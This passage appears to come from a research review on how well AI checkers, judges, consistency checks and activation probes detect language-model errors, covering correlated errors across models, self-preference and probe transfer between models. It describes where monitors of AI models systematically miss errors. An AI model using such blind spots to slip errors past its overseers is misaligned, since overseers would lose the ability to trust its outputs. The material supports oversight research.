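Still, the answer keys would have to be wrong very often to explain the whole drop. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B really caught 68% of both solvers' errors and never flagged a correct solution. Its measured sensitivity on Qwen3-32B's errors would fall to 17% only if three quarters of those apparent errors were correct answers. If a third were, it would be about 45%.

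Audits of other benchmarks suggest that a third is possible. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to check the labels in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. Between 31% and 37% of the errors by the five most accurate models were on images that both judges considered mislabelled.

Ansari and colleagues found a much higher share in physics. On four benchmarks, experts reviewed 250 questions for which the original grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model was at fault on 12, the question or key was flawed on 143, and the grading had rejected a correct answer on 95. Questions that a strong model always seems to fail are especially likely to have bad keys, so this share should be far higher than in Zhou and colleagues' data, where one failure in 64 attempts was enough. But only an audit of Zhou and colleagues' problems could establish how much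 the keys contributed.

### Proofs marked by people

*Hard2Verify* avoids most of this difficulty because mathematicians marked the reasoning itself. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which had no short final answer to check. The mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions, with the official solutions for reference, and found 780 wrong.

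All three models caught Sonnet's errors most easily, and Sonnet was also the weakest solver, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. Wrong answer keys are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. But solver strength can't be the only factor, since Gemini's errors were harder to catch than GPT-5's even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions.

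*Hard2Verify* also had each model judge its own solutions. On most problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. This suggests that checking is easier than solving. If so, a checker might not need to be as strong as the solver.

However, the comparison sets a low bar. If 58% of the steps are right, as in the full dataset, a checker that accepts everything also judges 58% of them correctly. In general, with a share $c$ of steps right,

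$$\text{share judged correctly} - c = (1-c)\,\text{Se} - c\,\text{FPR},$$

where $\text{Se}$ is sensitivity and $\text{FPR}$ is the false positive rate. The checker comes out ahead whenever its correct flags outnumber its false alarms. If it caught a quarter of the wrong steps and raised no false alarms, it would judge 69% of steps correctly while still missing three quarters of the errors.

Checkers varied widely in how many of the wrong steps they caught. *Hard2Verify* reports averages that imply Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of them and Llama-3.3-70B about 10%.

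Even the higher figure may overstate the checker's ability, because the mathematicians also marked a step as wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake. A checker that finds one error can get credit for several steps. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 87% when it judged every step, but 71% when it had to identify the first wrong one.

### Which reasoning errors are hardest to spot?

*Critical or Compliant?* planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about images. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error, and six models did the same task. It found that omissions were the hardest errors to spot.

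| Type of error | Caught by people | Caught by models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise or step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Fabricated detail | 66% | 50–88% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |

People also flagged 16% of the sound explanations, so they flagged omissions only moderately more often than they raised false alarms. In a smaller test, a model checked each explanation five times. It caught every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts, so asking the same checker again would not have found most of them.

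A better instruction helped much more. The model caught 31% of omissions with a general instruction and 79% with one that described the types of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases. With an instruction aimed specifically at omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half the sound explanations.

These errors were planted in moral reasoning, but similar omissions occur naturally in mathematics. GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem left out the case in which both people pick 2. *Hard2Verify* describes a checker that accepted a proof with a missing case and also accepted a general claim that the solver had proved for only one value.

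Ansari and colleagues found omissions among the errors that remain in a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. After correcting the benchmarks, they examined 45 questions that the model still got wrong in most of its attempts. In one, it accepted a claim about superconductivity that fails when electrons cannot move between sites, a case the question explicitly allowed.

Other solutions answered a slightly different question. In one, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. The model also used valid results where their conditions did not hold. A checker that looks only for contradictions or bad arithmetic could miss all of these errors. To catch them, it would have to compare the solution with the exact wording of the question and check that the conditions of each result hold.

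### Tests on frontier solvers in 2026

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on natural errors by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models wrote 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Physicists and AI models labelled the errors, and the lead author settled disagreements. The table shows results for six of the eight checkers when they weren't given the correct answer.

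| Checker | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 53% |

Qwen2.5-72B, the checker in Zhou and colleagues' main example, did little better than chance. Fable 5 caught more than twice as many errors, with far fewer false alarms. Zhou and colleagues' finding that a stronger checker helps only a little therefore does not extend to today's much better checkers. The labels limit how precisely this can be measured, because the physicists and the AI models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

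Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Zhou and colleagues' grading would count all 24 as sound, and would count it as a false alarm if a checker noticed the false step. Most of these errors did no harm, though, since the argument for the answer itself failed in only two of the solutions.

Giving checkers the correct answer raised their average sensitivity from 62% to 84%. But the gain came from solutions with a wrong final answer, which a checker can flag as wrong without following the argument. Sensitivity showed no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

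Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told the checkers that those answers were correct. Fable 5 had flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer to compare them with, but it now flagged only 19%. A wrong answer key can therefore mislead a checker that sees it, as well as the people measuring the checker's accuracy. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 answers they reviewed closely in this benchmark's key to be incorrect or physically flawed.

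Checkers also fall short of experts on university and olympiad proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had seven models grade university-level proofs by five frontier models, and reported that standard methods of using language models as judges agree poorly with experts. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted subtle errors in 48 olympiad solutions. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

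These three studies show how well checkers handle difficult reasoning today, but not whether the errors have become harder to catch since 2025. Zhou and colleagues compared errors by weak and strong solvers on the same problems, but none of these three studies does so for older and newer solvers.

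## What happens to consistency checks when models repeat or share their mistakes?

Consistency checks flag an answer when the generator fails to reproduce it. They need neither a source text nor a second model, but they can only catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

In semantic entropy, the best-known version, an entailment model compares the sampled answers in pairs and groups those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It was Paris" count as the same answer. The detector then computes the entropy $H$ from the share of answers in each group, and a value above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. Suppose a model names the composer of a film ten times. If six answers give one name, three give a second and one gives a third,

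$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

If nine answers give one name and one gives another, $H$ is about 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the earlier set of answers but pass this one, even if the nine matching answers were wrong.

### Repeated and unstable errors

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions three times each and looked at the questions that a model got wrong every time. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched, and as unstable if all three differed. One model made a repeated error when it answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the right answer was football. The same model made an unstable error when asked who composed *The Mission*, answering "various", James Horner and The Doors instead of Ennio Morricone.

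The researchers then scored each question by how much its answers disagreed, a simpler measure than semantic entropy. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 for unstable errors and from 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones.

Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Suppose the score is the share of answer pairs that differ. An unstable error, in which all three answers differ, always scores 1, the maximum, while a repeated error can score at most two thirds. This is like sorting patients by their test result and then reporting that the test works better on those who tested positive. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their score was almost perfectly correlated with the measure they had used to sort the errors.

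Some figures for repeated errors fall below 0.5, possibly because of how the sound group was defined. A question counted as sound if any of the three answers was right, so the group includes questions on which the model was mostly guessing.

To reduce the circularity, the researchers kept the same two groups of errors but changed how they scored them:

| What the detector measures | AUROC for unstable errors minus AUROC for repeated errors |
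|---|---|
| Disagreement between the three short answers | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Differences in wording between full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Differences in meaning between full responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Wording, with separate samples for sorting and scoring (one model) | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| Meaning, with separate samples for sorting and scoring (one model) | 0.02 to 0.29 |
| Signals from a single attempt (two models) | 0.04 to 0.16 |

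The last row is the strictest test because the detector doesn't compare attempts. This test was possible for two of the models, LLaDA and Dream. They fill in a whole answer gradually instead of writing it from left to right, so a detector can follow how the answer settles. The gap was statistically clear in four of the six tests, and AUROC for repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by about 0.1 AUROC rather than 0.4, and detectors that don't depend on disagreement can find some of them.

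The measured share of repeated errors depends on how strictly researchers match answers. Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors when researchers matched answers by shared words, but only 23% to 42% when they required each answer to imply the other. Some responses counted as repeated errors don't give an answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, replied three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and that it couldn't determine the answer.

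### Do larger models repeat more of their errors?

All four of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether repeated errors become more common as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used a stricter definition, counting an error as repeated only if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

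A consistency check catches a smaller share of errors when a new model makes fewer unstable errors but just as many repeated ones. Suppose the check catches 80% of unstable errors and 5% of repeated ones. If the old model made 300 unstable errors and 100 repeated ones, and the new model makes 50 and 100, the share of all errors it catches falls from 61% to 30%.

Tan and colleagues also compared four kinds of detector on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters:

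| AUROC | Repeated errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The first row is circular in the same way as before. A repeated error has an entropy of about zero by definition, and no sound answer can score much lower, so AUROC can't be much above 0.5. The other three methods don't compare samples, so their drops are better evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect.

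The finding about size is less secure. A wrong or ambiguous answer key would produce the same pattern, because a strong model would give the right answer every time and be marked wrong every time. Darshan and colleagues automatically rechecked 1,214 of LLaDA's repeated errors and reclassified only six as correct. But they used the same key, so the check could find correct answers in unusual wording but not mistakes in the key. Even if the number of repeated errors stayed steady, larger models may have learned the right answers to some questions while settling on one wrong answer to others.

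The problem extends to newer models. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, sampling each question 50 times per test. Ding concludes that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. In an exploratory check that included Claude Opus 4.7, confident errors also recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would predict.

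### Measuring shared mistakes

When a generator repeats an error, a different model may still expose it. LLaDA and Dream both answered the same 347 questions incorrectly. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them, but Dream gave three different answers on 181 of those 248. Asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. But Llama is five times larger and may have known many of the answers, so two equally strong models could share more errors.

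To find out, researchers have to allow for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A standard measure called error consistency compares the observed match $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the match expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

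If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, $k$ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and used the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their final choices. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Training models to follow instructions may contribute. Similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it.

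*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of more accurate models agreed more, even when the models came from different companies. On HELM, the fitted model predicts about 74% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the corresponding rise in agreement is only about five percentage points.

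Models choose some wrong options more often than others, but the chance figures assume they choose them all equally often. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning, 17 models chose among one right option and three wrong ones. The wrong option written by a person drew 22% of the errors, and the two written by a model drew about 39% each. Those shares would raise chance agreement only from 33% to 35%, but they are averages, and individual questions can be far more uneven. If one wrong option drew three quarters of the errors on every question and the other two split the rest evenly, unrelated models would agree 59% of the time, almost the figure on HELM.

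Tempting wrong options could also produce the trend with accuracy. A weak model may pick almost any option, while a strong one rules out the implausible options and, when it errs, picks the most plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither 2025 measure accounts for some wrong answers being closer to correct. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on a second model if both models pick the same wrong answer, but it does matter for predicting whether they would share errors on questions without options.

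Question difficulty seems to explain less, since Goel and colleagues found that similarity was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight rise for the hardest. One of their alternative measures, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend with accuracy.

Models share errors in forecasting as well as on multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The models' correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers they might have seen in training.

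### Stronger judges in 2026

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested much newer models as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each pair had only one wrong choice, so the judges' shared errors can't come from one wrong option being more tempting than another.

| 400 pairs from RewardBench | Average accuracy | Average correlation between errors |
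|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

The strongest judges came from three different companies, yet their errors were the most closely correlated. The average correlation between frontier judges was almost unchanged, at 0.47, after an adjustment for how hard each pair was. However, the adjustment measured difficulty by how the small models did, and a pair can be hard for a frontier model for other reasons.

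Wrong labels are a more serious concern. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that judges make their real mistakes independently. The errors of two judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would appear correlated at about 0.43, because both judges are marked wrong for the same correct choices. For two judges with a measured accuracy of 66%, the correlation would be only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors, but only on the small models, where the effect should be slight.

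A higher correlation doesn't mean more shared errors in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two. If two checkers have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Applied to the averages from RewardBench, the formula gives these results for a typical pair of judges:

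| | Small open models | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong | 16% | 5% |
| Share of one judge's errors that the other avoids | 53% | 40% |

Two strong judges are wrong together less than a third as often as two weak ones, so fewer errors get through overall. But when one strong judge is wrong, the other is less likely to disagree, so checking for disagreement would catch a smaller share of the errors.

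Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and compared the models' verdicts with probes on their activations. Two models both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, and two probes did so 9.1% of the time. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models gave their verdicts without training for the task.

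Choosing models from different families helped little. It reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another common type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The study also tested a consistency check that can catch some repeated errors by giving each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", in separate questions. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so when two models accept both, the check reveals a shared error without needing the correct answer. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the check could establish lower bounds of 2% to 11%. It misses the other errors because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is still consistent.

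### Adding more models

Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all errors, and for any two of them, a quarter of all errors get past both. The share that all three miss could be as high as a quarter or as low as zero.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate that pairwise correlations predicted. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and faulty answer keys may account for some of the shared failures. Multiple choice can also conceal shared failures, since a model may pick the right option by luck. On difficult science questions without options, all the models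 tested failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

Panels of judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), majority votes were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the nine judges had voted independently, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

Mixing strong and weak judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth as

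$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between errors. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled this number on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, at 93.3%, although they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

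### Checkers and their own errors

A judge can also favour answers from models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy.

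*Verification Mirage* found that checkers were also more likely to accept their own errors than another model's on questions about medical images. The adjusted odds ratios for its six small open models ranged from 2.3 to 8.5. If a checker accepted half of another model's wrong answers, a ratio of 2.3 would mean it accepted 70% of comparable errors of its own, and a ratio of 8.5 would mean 90%.

On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, so their sensitivity was 29%. Seeing the proposed answer might have swayed them, so the researchers hid it and had each model solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. A second attempt exposed few of these errors, just as resampling exposes few repeated errors in text.

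Mistakes can persist when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its answers. After five rounds of checking and revision, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the model still accepted them. It had corrected at most 6%.

Asking the model a narrower question worked somewhat better. When the second attempt disagreed with the accepted answer, the researchers identified a visible feature that would show which was right, then had the model look for it without seeing either answer. This check rejected 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

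## Does a probe trained on one model work on another?

In Tan and colleagues' comparison, probes were the best detectors of repeated errors, but the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same model. When a developer replaces that model, they can still run the new model's text through the old one and apply the probe there. They can instead move the probe to the new model, which avoids running a second model but requires some way of matching the two models' activations.

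### How training finds a direction

A linear probe turns a model's activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ into a probability of error, $p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on labelled examples to minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a sound example. Giving a real error a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the sum, but giving it 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. The model's own weights stay fixed. A simpler method takes the average activations of the errors, subtracts the average activations of the sound examples, and uses the difference as $\mathbf{w}$.

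A probe learns whatever separates errors from correct examples in its training data, including cues unrelated to truth. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove cues from the length or style of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. They paired correct answers with each word equally often, and did the same for wrong answers, so an answer's length or style could not reveal the label.

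On TriviaQA, the quiz questions used for training, an ordinary probe on the small model Gemma 2 2B scored 0.77 and the new one 0.76. On PopQA, a set of questions about more obscure subjects, the ordinary probe fell to 0.54 and the new one to 0.65. The ordinary probe had probably relied partly on features of TriviaQA answers. (The two probes also read activations at different positions in the text, which may explain some of the gap.)

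A probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it was trained on. If false statements raise the first activation in one model but the second in another, a probe that reads the first activation won't detect them in the other model, even though the information is just as clear there. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* shows this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. Probes copied directly from one to the other performed at chance.

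### Reading another model's text

Having the old model read the new model's text avoids this problem, because the probe still receives activations from the model it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, training a probe on each model's own long answers and testing it on answers from the other four. Training also slightly changed the reading model's weights, which raised AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B from 0.87 to 0.90. Scores on another model's text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the reading model's own text.

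Every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Subtler errors could explain this pattern, but Obeso and colleagues suggest a different cause. A larger model may state correct facts that the smaller model reading the text doesn't know, and the probe may flag them as fabricated. The drop in performance would then come from false alarms rather than missed errors. AUROC can't separate the two causes, because it falls both when errors score lower and when correct statements score higher.

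Mistakes in the labels could also lower the scores for larger models, if those models get fewer details wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels. In a check with planted errors, it caught 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as false. Suppose a more careful labeller catches 95% of false details and wrongly marks 3% of true ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. If 30% of a model's details are false, a perfect detector would score 0.95 against these labels. If only 10% are false, it would score 0.89, because true details would make up 22% of those labelled false instead of 7%.

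The test also leaves out many subtle errors. Obeso and colleagues looked for invented details, and they note that many factual errors are instead false claims about how real things are related. Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't make is one example. Their labels include some of these errors but don't target them, so the small loss of 0.02 to 0.04 applies mainly to invented details.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, ran a similar test on newer models, using short answers to TriviaQA questions. Their readers were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 12B. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers. But Qwen3-32B, the largest, was usually the best reader even for answers another model had written. Smaller readers lost more accuracy on answers from stronger generators, though they remained fairly competitive.

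### Why one model's activations can reveal another's errors

A probe on one model can predict another model's errors partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared probes trained on the answering model's activations with probes trained on another model's. Across all questions, the other model's activations were often just as useful. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a question that one model was likely to get wrong was usually one the other would get wrong too.

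Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the answering model's own activations now gave better predictions in every comparison. On mathematics, they had no advantage. All the factual probes, including those that used the model's own activations, scored substantially lower on these questions than on the full set.

This matters for an outdated reader because a new model will answer some questions that the old one could not, and the old model's activations may still signal failure on them. The new model may also make mistakes on questions that appear easy from the old model's activations. But *Masked by Consensus* didn't give the probes the answers, and a reader that is given an answer may detect that it is wrong.

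A strong enough model may be able to predict another model's errors without access to its internals. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models of about 70 billion parameters to predict whether each would answer exam questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success better than Llama3-70B predicted its own. But *HACK* (2025) found that a probe was worse at detecting a model's hallucinations when its training data was not specific to that model.

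### Leaving a generator out

If the generator works from a source text, a separate reader model can compare the answer with the source and needs less knowledge of its own. *Grounding Probes* tested this on RAGTruth. The reader processed the source, question and answer in one pass, and a linear probe used the average of its activations over the answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with readers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the same readers scored 0.42 to 0.73. That comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the readers had a single untuned prompt.

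The researchers then retrained the probes without the answers from one of the six generators and tested them on those answers. In one version, the researchers also removed the prompts for those answers from training, because other models had answered the same prompts. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, with an interval from −0.018 to +0.013. Leaving a generator out of training therefore barely reduced a probe's performance on that generator's answers.

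However, all six generators date from 2023. Three are different sizes of Llama 2 and two are OpenAI models, so when the researchers left out any of these five, the training data still included a closely related model. Only Mistral-7B had no related model there. The experiment shows that a probe can work on text from an unfamiliar model of the same period, but text from a 2026 model could differ far more.

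The scores for each generator give some indication of whether stronger models' errors were harder to detect. The table compares the probe on the 14-billion-parameter reader with a detector from *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026). That detector combines 18 kinds of signal from a 7-billion-parameter reader, and the most important is how much attention the reader gives to the source.

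| Generator | Answers with errors | AUROC, *Grounding Probes* | AUROC, Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The linear probe did worst on the two OpenAI models, which made the fewest errors. Its training data included answers from both, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. The two models' errors may have been subtler, but the test set contained only 42 faulty answers from GPT-4, too few for a precise score. Singh and colleagues' detector, however, did slightly better on GPT-4 than on any other generator. Its test may have been easier, since their data split could have put answers to the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Together, these results are at most weak evidence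 that GPT-4's errors were harder for probes to detect.

Changing the dataset lowered the probes' scores much more than changing the generator did. When *Grounding Probes* applied its RAGTruth probes to summaries in HaluEval, AUROC was 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 on RAGTruth summaries. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third, where the probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57. New models are often used for new kinds of task, so a test that changes only the generator may understate the loss.

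### Moving the probe into another model

To move a probe, researchers need to know how the two models' activations correspond, and they can learn this from ordinary text. They run the same sentences through both models and record a pair of activations for each sentence, $\mathbf{h}_A$ from the old model and $\mathbf{h}_B$ from the new one. They then fit a map that predicts one from the other, $\mathbf{h}_A \approx M\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{c}$. Substituting this into the old probe's score gives

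$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_A \approx \mathbf{w}^\top (M\mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{c}) = (M^\top \mathbf{w})^\top \mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c}.$$

So $M^\top\mathbf{w}$ is a set of weights that works on the new model's activations, even if the new model has more of them. Nobody has to label examples for the new model.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used this method to move probes between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Some probes separated true from false answers, and others separated positive from negative reviews. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of probes trained directly on the new model. For example, if chance is 0.50 and a directly trained probe scores 0.90, a moved probe that scores 0.84 keeps 0.34 of the 0.40 above chance, or 85%.

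Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, let the map rotate the activations but not stretch or shrink them. They fitted it on 600 sentences and tested 30 pairings of six models from four families. Probes for harmful requests performed nearly as well after the move, scoring 0.97 to 0.98. Moved probes for telling true from false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the same type of probe trained on the new model.

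Maps more flexible than a rotation predicted the activations of ordinary sentences better but transferred probes less well. About 97% of the variation in those activations lay in a quarter of the possible directions. Preserving the other directions barely improves a flexible map's predictions, so fitting the map shrinks them, whereas a rotation preserves all directions equally. About 20% of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of a probe for the difficulty of mathematics problems lay in the directions that flexible maps shrink.

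How well a probe transfers also depends on how it was trained. Alpman and Altun found that a probe based on the simple difference between class averages transferred best. A probe that corrected almost fully for the spread of examples within each class scored 0.85 on TruthfulQA when trained on the new model, but only 0.60 when trained on the original model and applied to the new one. The correction gives weight to faint distinctions, which are less likely to match between models.

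*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* uses its anchor prompts instead of a map. It describes each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(a_j)}{\lVert\mathbf{g}(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}(a_j)\rVert}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ joins the activations from all layers into one list, and $a_j$ is the $j$-th anchor. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change these angles, and models of any size produce the same number of them. In Alpman and Altun's tests, however, their rotation scored 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC higher than this method.

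### From a small model to a large one

In the most striking result with anchors, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 when moved to a Llama with 70 billion, almost as high as the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe of this kind scored only 0.68 on the small model itself. This fits the idea that larger models represent correct answers more clearly. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave results near chance.

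But this probe predicted which option in a multiple-choice question was correct, using the activations just before the model answered, rather than detecting errors in the answer. If the model chose correctly 90% of the time between two options, a probe that only detected its upcoming choice would score about 0.90, yet it would catch no mistakes because it would always agree with the model. Anchored probes can detect the model's choice, since those trained to predict it scored above 0.98 after being moved. The large model's probe may have detected more than that, but a score over all questions doesn't show how it did on the ones the model got wrong.

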